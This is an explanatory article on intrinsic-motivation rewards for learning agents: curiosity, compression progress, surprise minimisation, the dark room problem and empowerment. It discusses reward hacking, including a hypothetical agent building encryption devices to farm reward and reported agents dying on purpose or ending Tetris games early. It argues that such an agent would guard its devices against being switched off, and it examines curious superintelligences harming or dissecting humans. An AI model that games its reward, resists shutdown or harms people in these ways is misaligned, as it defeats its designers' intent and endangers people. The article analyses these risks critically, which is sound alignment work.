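Rewarding an agent for one-step learning progress can work worse than letting it wander at random, as Bhaskara and Wang found in the grid world where they tested Curiosity-Critic. Half of the 900 cells each had a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the fixed pictures was 2.35 with random wandering, 2.94 with the reward for one-step learning progress, and 1.86 with Curiosity-Critic. With raw prediction error as the reward, it was 7.11, about what one gets by guessing grey for every pixel.

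Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for learning progress to the high variance of an error measured from one sample. Memorization probably contributes too. Training on a random picture moves the model's predictions slightly towards that picture, so its error on that picture falls, even though the next picture is no easier to predict. The same false progress appears in the dice room if the program ignores the model's size.

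In the last 5,000 steps, the Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71 percent of its time among the fixed pictures, compared with 43 percent for the random walker. The model's error there was still well above zero, so the agent still had something to learn. Because the reward depends on learning progress, this apparent preference for predictable surroundings should disappear once the error stops falling.

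In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea (2024) compared six rewards for agents in generated worlds of 100 places. Some worlds had traps that were easy to enter and hard to leave, and some had regions where actions had random results. One of the rewards was information gain, measured as the change in the world model's probabilities after each observation. No reward was best in every case. On average, information gain was best for finding every place and for learning an accurate model, while a novelty reward spread the agent's visits most evenly. The layout had a large effect. Novelty was among the best rewards when the places formed a straight line, but among the worst for discovery and accuracy when they branched like a tree.

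Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded for surprise came to spend most of their time in the random region. Agents rewarded for information gain drifted towards random behaviour, because their reward had shrunk to zero and every action looked equally good. In these worlds, an agent that acts at random spends most of its time in the trap. An agent with nothing left to learn therefore tends to end up wherever it is hard to leave, whether or not that place is predictable.

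### An agent that hides patterns from itself

Schmidhuber has also recommended compression progress for purposes beyond exploration. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He expected such an AI to do science and make art, since both reveal hidden regularities. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, suggested that the AI would make more compression progress by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random secret key, show the AI the result, and then reveal the key.

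Suppose that a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like coin flips, and the agent's compressor needs a million bits to store it. When the key appears, the whole stream shrinks to "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". If the world model already includes the encryption method, that takes 256 bits for the key and about 20 for the length. The reward is

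1,000,000 − 276 = 999,724 bits.

The device then picks a new key and starts again. An agent whose sensors take in a million bits a second could collect almost a million bits of reward a second for as long as the device works, compared with a one-time total of 382 bits in the workshop. As long as the compressor never does worse than storing the raw data, the total reward can't exceed the number of bits the sensors take in, and the device brings the agent within 0.03 percent of that limit.

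The trick requires encryption. A screen that showed a fresh random string of 100 digits and then repeated it would also give a reward at first. But a good world model would soon learn to predict the repeat, and the reward would stop. An agent that knows a stream is encrypted still can't predict the digits until it has the key. A compressor with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 keys and find the right one after a few hundred digits, which would leave almost no progress to make. But Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, and the objection holds for them.

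One possible fix is to penalize computation. Schmidhuber's paper includes a version of the reward that adds the logarithm of the running time to the description length, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the time. If copying the stream takes a million operations and decrypting it takes ten million, the penalty rises from about 20 bits to about 23, and the device loses about 3 of its 999,724 bits.

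A larger penalty, of one bit for every nine operations, would eliminate the net reward from the device. It would also eliminate the reward for any scientific theory that needs many more than nine operations for each bit of data it explains, which probably includes most of physics.

Another repair is to ignore data that the agent caused. This rules out the device, but it also reduces the workshop's reward from 382 bits to zero, because every picture there results from the agent's own button presses. Experiments in general would no longer be rewarded. Schmidhuber wanted the agent to create new regularities as well as find them, so the repair would remove much of what he wanted.

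A narrower rule might exclude only regularities that the agent put into the data. The agent chose the million zeros, so it would get no reward for rediscovering them. This is more promising, but it requires a way to tell what the agent knew when it built the device, rather than just what its compressor could use. The agent could also avoid knowing the hidden pattern in advance by having someone else choose it from a long list of simple ones. Arbital describes this as a general difficulty with such patches, because when designers penalize one unwanted option, the next best is often a close variant of it.

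The objection is right about what would earn the most reward, but it is weaker as a prediction of what agents will do. Nobody has seen an agent build such a device, and the agents in the experiments above had no means of doing so. A policy that learns from small steps of reward might settle on ordinary exploration and never lead the agent to build one.

An agent that did find it would depend heavily on a predictable world. Its devices would need a steady power supply, working parts and protection from anyone who wanted to switch them off. The agent would therefore have strong instrumental reasons to keep its surroundings orderly, even though its reward would come from streams that look like noise.

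### Would a curious AI keep people?

In 2023, Elon Musk's safety plan for his new AI company, xAI, was to make its AI curious. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting (Fortune, 2023). Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be interested in people, at least at first.

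Curiosity would protect people from an AI only if the AI really pursued it, people were more interesting than anything the AI could put in their place, the AI's interest lasted, and satisfying that interest required leaving people alive and free. Critics have attacked each of these premises.

Scott Alexander doubted that developers could give an AI the right kind of curiosity in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Developers would reward behaviour that looks curious, but several different goals would produce that behaviour. An AI that explored ruins in Guatemala and the moons of Neptune might want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could get that knowledge by emptying the solar system.

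The next premise is harder to support than Musk's comparison with planets suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that the AI would compare people with every other use of the same resources, including things that don't exist yet. Musk says in the podcast that robots would be less interesting because they are all the same, but Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make them different. Compression progress makes this objection quantitative, because the encryption device already supplies a sensor with close to the limit of learnable structure, and no human society could supply much more. Alexander had suggested something similar, that most formal definitions of curiosity probably have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that scores higher than people do but that people would find very boring.

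Schmidhuber gives the best reason to doubt that the interest would last. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, lose interest once they understand it, and then find other AIs like themselves the most interesting source of information. His theory implies this, because a reward for learning progress ends when there is nothing left to learn. Alexander compares such an AI to scientists who built a colony of happy rats, found out what happened, and went back to other experiments.

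One could reply that people, unlike rats in a cage, keep inventing things, so there would always be something new to learn. Musk makes a similar argument in his restatement in the 2026 podcast, where he describes xAI's mission as understanding the universe and argues that an AI pursuing it would want to know where humanity is going. Mowshowitz answers that this question is easiest to settle if humanity stops changing, and that an AI could make the universe easier to understand in ways few people would like.

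His answer holds for an AI whose goal is to have understood everything, because simplifying the world would help it get there. It doesn't hold for an AI whose goal is compression progress, which gains nothing from a dead planet it can already predict. Musk's wording covers both kinds. The second kind has some reason to preserve people while it is still learning from them, because it could not undo their destruction and might later find that it had missed something.

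Even then, the AI would not have to treat people well. Alexander points out that scientists who are curious about fruit flies usually harm them. The AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study the rest in simulations only as detailed as it needed. A reward for learning or compression would compare these methods with watching a free society only by how many bits each one saves and how soon.

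Musk also said in the podcast that he doesn't expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. How the AI treats people would then depend on its values, and he no longer relies on curiosity alone to produce good ones. He intends to tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to "expand human consciousness", a separate instruction to care about people.

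## Reward for low surprise and the dark room problem

Rewards for prediction error and for learning progress disappear once the agent can predict its surroundings. Berseth and colleagues instead penalized their Tetris agent for reaching surprising states, which gave it a lasting reason to stay in familiar ones. They call the method SMiRL, for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists and philosophers were already debating the idea behind it, and the dark room problem comes from that debate.

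### How SMiRL works

SMiRL deals with one episode at a time, meaning one round of a game or task. After each action, the program computes how probable the new state s(t) is under a density model that it has fitted to the earlier states of the same episode. The reward is the logarithm of this probability:

r(t) = log₂ p( s(t) | earlier states of this episode )

The program then refits the model with the new state included. Before the next action, the policy receives the state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far. When the episode ends, the program discards the model, and the next episode starts with an empty history.

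The Tetris board had 4 columns and 10 rows, and the model recorded how often a block had occupied each of the 40 squares. It treated the squares as independent, so the probability of a board was the product of 40 separate probabilities. If every square has been full a tenth of the time, an empty board scores

40 × log₂ 0.9 = −6.1 bits,

and a board with a single three-square piece on it scores

37 × log₂ 0.9 + 3 × log₂ 0.1 = −15.6 bits.

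Each block in a usually empty square adds about 3 bits of surprise per step until the agent clears the block or the model adapts to it.

Because the model adapts, moving to a state that is very surprising at first can keep total surprise low in the long run. Suppose an agent has watched 100 rolls in the dice room and can now walk into the dark room. Its model counts observations, starting from one imaginary sighting of each of the seven possible ones, the six faces and darkness. The first look at the dark room has a probability of 1/107, which gives 6.7 bits of surprise, compared with about 2.6 for another roll. From the 21st look onwards, darkness is less surprising than a roll, and after about 55 steps the agent's total surprise is lower than if it had stayed. If 400 steps remain, moving produces 370 bits of surprise in total and staying produces about 1,040.

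With only 50 steps left, the agent would do better to stay with the dice. The best choice depends on what the agent has already seen and how much time remains, so the policy needs the model's parameters and the step count. Without them, the agent would seem to receive different rewards in the same state for no reason.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a robot that builds a shelter. The robot encounters unfamiliar sights while building, but its view from inside the shelter changes much less than the weather. They also show that the total surprise of an episode is, on average, at least the total entropy of the states the policy visits. Training to reduce surprise therefore pushes the policy towards a narrower range of states.

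### What the four rooms cost

The table gives the reward per step, in bits, after the model has settled. The last column shows what the same reward would be with a world model that accounts for order and the agent's actions.

| Room | SMiRL's density | Model that tracks order and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 |
| Dice room | −2.585 | −2.585 |
| Pattern room | −1 | 0 |
| Workshop, always the same button | 0 | 0 |
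| Workshop, all four buttons at random | −2 | 0 |

The agent is penalised 1 bit per step forever in the pattern room, as it is with the alternating red and green light, even if it knows the whole string. In the workshop, the agent does best by choosing one button and never touching the others. The reward favours states that don't change, even when the agent could learn the rules by which other states change.

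An agent whose model tracked order would tolerate the pattern room and any use of the workshop, but it would not prefer them to the dark room. Their structure would no longer lower the agent's reward, but it would not raise it either.

For robots and for the shooting game Doom, Berseth and colleagues replaced the frequencies with bell curves, one for each measurement. Halving a curve's width adds 1 bit of reward for that measurement at every step. The reward has no upper limit, so an agent that is almost still can always get more by becoming stiller.

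### Braced at the edge of a cliff

The tests used environments that become disordered on their own. In two Doom scenarios, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies. A simulated humanoid started in a random pose, sliding towards a cliff at a metre per second, and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a treadmill it learned to jump forward, and on a narrow pedestal it kept its balance while the program pushed it and threw boxes at it. Agents rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, since there are many more ways to fall than to stand.

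Berseth and colleagues' Tetris agent had no deaths after 3,000 rounds of training, but they had to change the rules to get such results. In Doom, the agents learned to get killed as quickly as possible because death returned them to the familiar opening, so the experimenters made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep surprise low by piling pieces into one tower and ending the game early, so the experimenters let the episode continue on a fresh board and still counted the old history when measuring surprise.

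Burda and colleagues' curious agents avoided death because dying returned them to the game's familiar opening. The humanoid results are more robust. In a further experiment, episodes had a fixed length, so a fall could not end them early. The agents still learned to avoid falling on the cliff and the pedestal, though they had trouble learning this on the treadmill.

In HauntedHouse, the maze with the safe room, SMiRL needed an exploration bonus, which meant rewarding the agent for both familiarity and novelty. The two rewards can work together because they depend on different histories. SMiRL's density covers only the current episode, while the bonus reflects visits over all of training. A room that the agent has rarely reached in training can therefore earn the bonus and still become familiar within a few steps of the agent's arrival.

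SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. It sped up learning in a walking task and in one of the Doom scenarios, where unusual states mostly meant falls or injuries. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to the reward of an agent that manages people's energy use through prices, with the aim of sparing them an unstable system. The states there describe what people do, so less surprise means their energy use changes less from day to day. But the added term measures only how regular their behaviour is, so it would be just as high if they were regularly too cold.

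### Where the method should fail

Berseth and colleagues also measured which environments suit the method. They estimated the entropy of the states that three agents visit: one acting at random, one rewarded for novelty with RND, and one trained with SMiRL. The "relative entropy gap" adds the two trained agents' differences from random:

gap = (RND − random) + (SMiRL − random)

A negative gap means that random behaviour already produces plenty of disorder for the SMiRL agent to remove. A positive gap means that little happens unless an agent seeks it out.

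| Game | Random | RND | SMiRL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 208.4 | 196.3 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | +14.3 |

On this basis they expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games. The gap is a reasonable guide, but it can be measured only after training, so designers can't use it to foresee problems. It also shows only that there is disorder to remove, not that removing it is useful. In Assault, which has the largest negative gap here, the SMiRL agent hides at the left of the screen, although it is also good at shooting ships. In River Raid, the trained agent's entropy was slightly higher than the random agent's, so training had failed even to reduce entropy.

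In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built one environment where minimizing surprise led an agent to do nothing and another where it led the agent to act. In the first, a maze where nothing moves except the agent, the surprise minimizer stood still. In the second, a field of randomly moving butterflies, it chased and caught them, because a caught butterfly stops moving. An agent rewarded for surprise instead found its way through the maze and avoided the butterflies.

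The butterfly agent is more informative than the one that stands still. Both have the same reward, but only the butterfly agent can make its surroundings more predictable, by removing the moving butterflies. On the smaller of the two maps, though, even an agent acting at random caught most of the butterflies.

### A target made of history

The density normally starts empty, but experimenters can fill it beforehand. Berseth and colleagues loaded it with a picture of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. In the walking task, they loaded it with eight recordings of a walking robot, which made learning faster still and reduced falls.

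The same change can reverse the agent's choice between the dice room and the dark room. Suppose the counts start with 1,000 imaginary rolls of the die, and an episode lasts 500 steps. Staying in the dice room gives a total surprise of about 1,295 bits. Moving to the dark room at once gives 1,375 bits, because darkness stays unfamiliar for too long. The agent should therefore spend the whole episode in the dice room, even though the rolls are still just as random.

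SMiRL trains an agent to return to whatever states its history contains, not to a fixed kind of order. It favors an unchanging state only because an agent that starts with an empty history can fill it with almost anything, and repeating one state produces the least surprise. A designer who puts states in the history before training is therefore specifying a goal.

### Seeking and avoiding surprise by turns

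Several later methods combine the two opposite rewards, hoping that each will correct the other's main failure. In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) train a policy with two components, one to maximize surprise and the other to minimize it.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, make the two compete for one body. An Explore policy acts for a number of steps, then a Control policy takes over. Control earns reward for familiar observations, and Explore earns reward for leaving Control in a place where it can't get them. Fickinger and colleagues explain why neither reward is enough alone with an identity that holds when different states never look the same:

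entropy of observations = average noise in the visited states + entropy of which states the agent visits

An agent that spends equal time in the dice room and the dark room has 0.5 × 2.585 + 1 = 2.29 bits of entropy. Staying in the dark room makes both terms zero. A dark room is defined as any state whose own noise is as low as possible, so it need not be dark. In a world of flickering screens, it would be the screen that flickers least.

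The experiments used small worlds where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall so they couldn't see the lights. When a switch could stop the lights, SMiRL agents learned to press it, while RND agents did not.

The competition between Control and Explore produced the most elaborate behaviour. In a world with one quiet and one noisy room, Control first learned to walk to the quiet room. Explore learned to walk back and go as far as possible from the door. Control then learned to use its first turn to enter the quiet room and shut the door, making it harder for Explore to get out. This does not show that Control wanted quiet surroundings for their own sake, because the disturbance was part of the training and shutting the door directly increased Control's reward.

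Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose its own direction. Before each episode, an algorithm picks either the reward for surprise or the reward against it. Afterwards, it receives a score for the choice:

score = | entropy of the agent's states − entropy of a random agent's states | / entropy of a random agent's states

Over many episodes, the algorithm settles on seeking either surprise or familiarity, whichever lets the agent make more difference. It chose surprise in the maze and familiarity in Tetris. On the butterfly map, the agent learned to catch butterflies when they were few, because a random agent caught hardly any, and to avoid them when they were many, because a random agent caught plenty. An agent of this type prefers to change whatever would otherwise happen, whether that creates order or disorder.

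Results for the plain surprise minimizer also vary between laboratories. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did well in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, where low entropy goes with avoiding the cars. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer scored zero in the same game. Fickinger and colleagues reported the best three of six runs for each method. This selection and the different learning algorithms may each explain part of the difference.

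### The dark room argument

SMiRL takes its inspiration from the free energy principle, a theory of living things that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. On this theory, organisms survive by avoiding surprise. They can't usually calculate surprise directly, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense. Instead, they reduce a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than surprise:

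free energy = surprise + distance of the organism's beliefs from the correct ones

Suppose a place is bright with probability 0.9 by day and 0.1 by night, and an animal wakes there with no idea of the time. Brightness has a probability of 0.5, so seeing it carries 1 bit of surprise. The animal should then conclude that it is day with probability 0.9. If it still thinks day and night are equally likely, its belief is 0.74 bits away from the correct one, and its free energy is the sum of the two, 1.74 bits. It can remove the 0.74 bits by updating its belief. To lower the remaining 1 bit, it has to act so that it gets observations its model makes more probable.

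People who hear this tend to make the same objection. A paper by Friston and two colleagues, which the blog post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes, describes friends replying that they ought to close their eyes or head for a dark room. Written out, the argument is:

1. Animals act to keep their surprise, averaged over time, as low as possible.
2. A dark, unchanging room gives the lowest surprise there is.
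3. An animal can find such a room and stay there.
4. Therefore animals should find dark rooms and stay in them.
5. Most animals do nothing of the kind, so they do not act only to minimize surprise.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a recent version of the dark room problem and concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, quotes his argument and rejects it. *The Problems with Prediction* argues that the dark room problem is a cluster of worries: whether the theory has any content when its defenders state it so generally, whether it can specify which surroundings an animal will seek, and whether it can explain exploration. Answering one of these does not settle the others.

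### Organisms expect food and warmth

Friston, Thornton and Clark argue that a dark room can be surprising. Their 2012 paper is a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who speaks for Friston, distinguishes the entropy of sensations themselves, H(s), from their average surprise under the animal's model, H(s | m). Darkness makes the entropy small, but the average surprise also depends on what the animal expects, so an animal that doesn't expect darkness can still be surprised by it. Cave-dwelling species stay in the dark because their models fit caves.

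Thornton, as the information theorist, replies that the theory can accommodate whatever an animal does if it allows the animal any expectations at all, and that it predicts animals will sit in the dark if it allows none. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, all designed to minimize surprise, when a pink blob comes into view. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, so it wanders off to a back room and ends up in front of a tartan flag. A third has a human understanding of the world, so it recognizes the blob as an elephant standing on the pitch and flees.

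The physicist answers that evolution selects between such models, because for any environment there is one model with the lowest average free energy. Clark, the philosopher, objects that many species share a woodland, each with its own way of life, and that it is hard to see which is optimal. This objection seems right. Even if selection explains where an animal's expectations come from, the content of those expectations is still what makes it leave the room. An animal that has learned the routines of a dark room and of a lit room where food arrives every day at noon can predict both equally well, so any remaining difference in surprise has to come from expecting food more than darkness.

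For the reply to work, the expectation of food must also persist despite any amount of evidence against it. SMiRL's density, by contrast, keeps learning. Even after 100 rolls of the die, 20 looks at darkness were enough to make darkness less surprising than the die. An animal whose expectations changed as easily would find hunger normal after a hungry month. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) defends such "optimistic predictions" as the source of action. But a prediction that stays optimistic however badly things go amounts to a preference. Kiefer, who is sympathetic to the theory, says that in computer models this built-in distribution works much like a hand-written reward function. He adds that this is not essential to the theory, since some versions use a single model for both predicting and preferring.

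Engineers can get the same behaviour without mentioning prediction. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes artificial agents with a preferred range for each of several internal quantities, such as energy and temperature, and a penalty for leaving it. An agent like this would walk out of a dark room when its battery ran low. *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) reports an argument that living things work this way too, and that keeping one's internal balance can look from the outside like minimizing prediction error. In one example, an agent learned to bounce a ball because the ball's regular behaviour helped it keep that balance, so predictability was useful to the agent as a means rather than an end.

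This reply therefore relies on a built-in preference. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that prior preferences keep humans out of dark rooms, though a bat might not mind being in one.

### Curiosity as part of the theory

Another defence gives the animal a reason to explore. In 2020, Sun and Firestone revived the dark room problem, arguing that the usual answers risk making the theory untestable. One of those answers is that exploring now prevents surprises later. They objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which have no obvious payoff of that sort. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an agent planning ahead minimizes expected free energy:

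expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

Here the program measures surprise against the observations the agent prefers. A plan that teaches the agent a lot can therefore score better than one that keeps it close to those observations.

Suppose an agent choosing between the dark room and the pattern room has preferences that give darkness a probability of 0.4 and each digit 0.3. Measured against these preferences, darkness carries 1.32 bits of surprise a step and a digit carries 1.74. While the agent is still learning the string, each digit also brings 1 bit of information, and subtracting this leaves 0.74 bits, so the agent leaves the dark room. With these preferences, curiosity keeps it away for only the 100 steps it takes to learn all 100 digits. After that, the digits bring no new information, and the agent goes back to the dark room because darkness is less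 surprising.

Seth and colleagues say that the information term follows naturally from the mathematics and wasn't added for convenience. Three of the same researchers, Millidge, Seth and Buckley, later showed that much depends on which mathematics one starts from. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021) compares two ways for an agent to pursue a desired distribution of observations. The agent can make its observations as probable as possible under that distribution, or it can make the full distribution of its observations match the desired one.

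Suppose the desired distribution is 60 percent darkness and 40 percent light. An agent that maximizes probability stays in the dark all the time, because darkness is the most probable observation. An agent that matches the distribution spends 40 percent of its time in the light. Its objective differs from the other by exactly one term:

mismatch = expected surprise under the desired distribution − entropy of future observations

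Reducing the mismatch means increasing the entropy of what the agent will see, and Millidge and colleagues show that the information gain comes from this increase. Maximizing probability has the opposite effect and discourages gathering information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) concludes that an agent that maximizes probability learns only as much about the world as it needs for control.

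This weakens the defence considerably. The argument began with an agent that avoids surprise, but the agent that leaves the dark room has an objective that also rewards a varied future. Both can be called minimizers of some kind of free energy, but the second agent leaves the room because of the reward for variety.

The simpler claim, that exploring now prevents surprise later, holds only where the agent would otherwise be surprised. The agent in HauntedHouse searched for doors because enemies were chasing it, though it learned to do this only with the help of an exploration bonus. In a room where nothing ever happens, more knowledge would not lower future surprise. Seth and colleagues grant that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, such as ones that predict eye movements, rather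 than as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

### Rooms that do not stay quiet

The remaining reply to the dark room problem is that no room stays quiet. Berseth and colleagues argue that outside video games, weather, other agents and accidents cause surprises without the agent's involvement, and that people build houses and lay water pipes largely to avoid such surprises. An agent that did nothing would soon find its surroundings changing.

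Of the three replies, only this one explains the agent's behavior by predictability itself. The Tetris agent clears rows, and the humanoid keeps its balance, because doing nothing would lead to greater surprise. But the reply explains why agents act without making the dark room any less attractive. The agents that switched off the flashing lights were making a dark room because they hadn't found one, and Control learned to shut itself into one. A capable agent in an unpredictable world would work hard to reach a state in which it no longer had to.

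In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) plans an environment where limited resources would make these otherwise stable resting places unsustainable. This should get an agent moving if running out of energy lowers its reward, but a reward for low surprise doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a SMiRL agent can see its battery level and has to make regular trips to a charger to keep the battery charged. The readings and the scenery then keep changing, and every change adds surprise. A flat battery always gives the same reading, so after some unfamiliar readings on the way down, the agent's surprise falls towards zero for the rest of the episode. To make it recharge, a designer would have to fill its history with readings from a charged battery or reward it for staying charged.

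## Empowerment and its dependence on predictable effects

In the workshop, an agent rewarded for low surprise does best to pick one button and leave the other three alone. Empowerment rewards the agent for having all four buttons available, whether or not it ever presses them. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed this reward as a utility function for any agent that can sense and act. The proposal was motivated by the observation that many of the things organisms seek also give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places it can reach, and money does something similar for a person. Counting an agent's possible actions doesn't reliably measure its options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Empowerment therefore measures options using information theory, which deals with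 both problems.

### From actions to observations

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an action A and the observation S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the observation for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took, and H(S | A) is the average entropy once they know it. The result depends on how often the agent takes each action. If it always takes the same one, knowing the action doesn't reduce the entropy.

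Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can give. Engineers use it for the most information that a noisy line can carry reliably. Empowerment is the capacity of the line that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors:

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose one button normally turns a screen red and another turns it green, but with probability p the machine swaps the two colours. An agent that presses both buttons equally often sees both colours equally often, so the entropy of the colour, H(S), is 1 bit. Once the button is known, the remaining uncertainty about the colour is the entropy of the swap, H(p). By symmetry, pressing both buttons equally often maximises the mutual information between button and colour, so the agent's empowerment is 1 − H(p) bits.

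| Chance of a swap | Entropy left once the button is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The last row is correct, because a machine that always does the opposite of what is on its labels is as reliable as one that always matches them.

If every action has one certain outcome, H(S | A) is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce.

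### What the agent could do

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what an agent can do rather than what it actually does, as Klyubin and colleagues stress. An agent that sits idle in the workshop has the same empowerment as one that presses buttons all day. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge*, a 2026 paper on human power, treats the action probabilities that achieve the maximum as a way to score the state, not as a forecast of behaviour.

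*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has potential empowerment, because any of the trails down is available. This is what "empowerment" means in this section. A hiker who keeps walking down different trails has effective empowerment, which is the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, describe the two as having many options and using many options. They computed effective empowerment from recordings of agents playing three Atari games and Minecraft. In these recordings, the variety of what an agent saw was closely correlated with how much it learned, and both were less closely correlated with effective empowerment.

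Taking the maximum also keeps redundant actions from lowering an agent's empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, its actions would carry only 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two states.

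The standard method for finding the maximum, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it calculates the difference d, in bits, between that action's outcomes and the average outcomes across all actions. It multiplies the action's probability by 2^d, rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats. In this example, the odd action starts with a probability of 0.01 and has a d of 6.64 bits, so its probability is multiplied by 100. The probabilities of the other 99 actions hardly change before rescaling. After one round, the odd action has a probability of one half, and the others share the rest.

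### Several steps ahead

N-step empowerment treats each sequence of n actions as a single action and measures how much information about it the observation after the last step can carry. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, where a fifth of the moves went in a random direction. It ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits and was lower in the corners than in the middle. It also rose near a waiting passenger, even though the program had not been told that taxis are for carrying people, because picking the passenger up was one more way to affect the world.

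An agent's empowerment can depend on whether it has to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose the two-button machine flips a coin once, before the agent arrives, to decide whether its colours are permanently swapped. An agent that fixes two presses in advance can't control the final colour, so its two-step empowerment is zero. If it can look at the screen after the first press, it knows how to get either colour with the second, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Researchers call these the open-loop and closed-loop versions. Most early work used the open-loop version because it is easier to compute.

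### What the four rooms are worth

| Room | Highest entropy of the next observation | Entropy left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice room | 2.585 | 2.585 | 0 |
| Pattern room, string unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern room, string known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

The workshop still gives 2 bits on the millionth step, long after the agent has learned what every button does. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 200 bits, and staying in any other room is worth nothing. None of the earlier rewards has this pattern. The rewards for curiosity and learning progress fade in the workshop within a few steps, and under the reward for low surprise, the workshop is at best equal to the dark room.

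The preference is narrow. Once the agent knows the string, the pattern room is perfectly predictable and has more structure than the workshop, but the agent has zero empowerment there because it can't affect the room.

### Noise that does not matter

Suppose someone puts a second screen in the workshop that shows a roll of a die at every step. Call the roll N. The chain rule of information theory splits what the two screens together reveal about the action:

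I(A; S, N) = I(A; S) + I(A; N | S)

The last term is the information that the roll adds about the action for someone who has already seen the picture. If the roll is independent of the action and its effect taken together, this term is zero, and

I(A; S, N) = I(A; S).

The equation holds however often the agent takes each action, including at the frequencies that maximize the mutual information, so the die doesn't change the agent's empowerment. The die raises the entropy of the observation from 2 bits to 4.585, and the entropy that remains once the action is known from 0 to 2.585, so the difference is still 2 bits. A television showing static wouldn't change the agent's empowerment either, whatever the size of its screen.

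The proof holds only if the agent observes the noise separately. Suppose the pictures were numbered from 1 to 4, and both screens were replaced with one that showed only the sum of the picture's number and the roll. A total of 6 could then come from any of the four buttons, and the agent's empowerment would fall to half a bit.

The noise also has to be independent of the effects, not just the actions. Suppose we take the two-button machine with a swap probability of 0.5 and add a lamp that lights whenever the colours are swapped. The lamp lights at random, regardless of which button the agent presses. But someone who sees both the colour and the lamp can tell which button it was, so the lamp raises the agent's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. The agent still can't choose the colour. It controls only whether the colour and the lamp match. Empowerment therefore measures how well actions can be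 identified from their effects, even if those effects are of no use to anyone.

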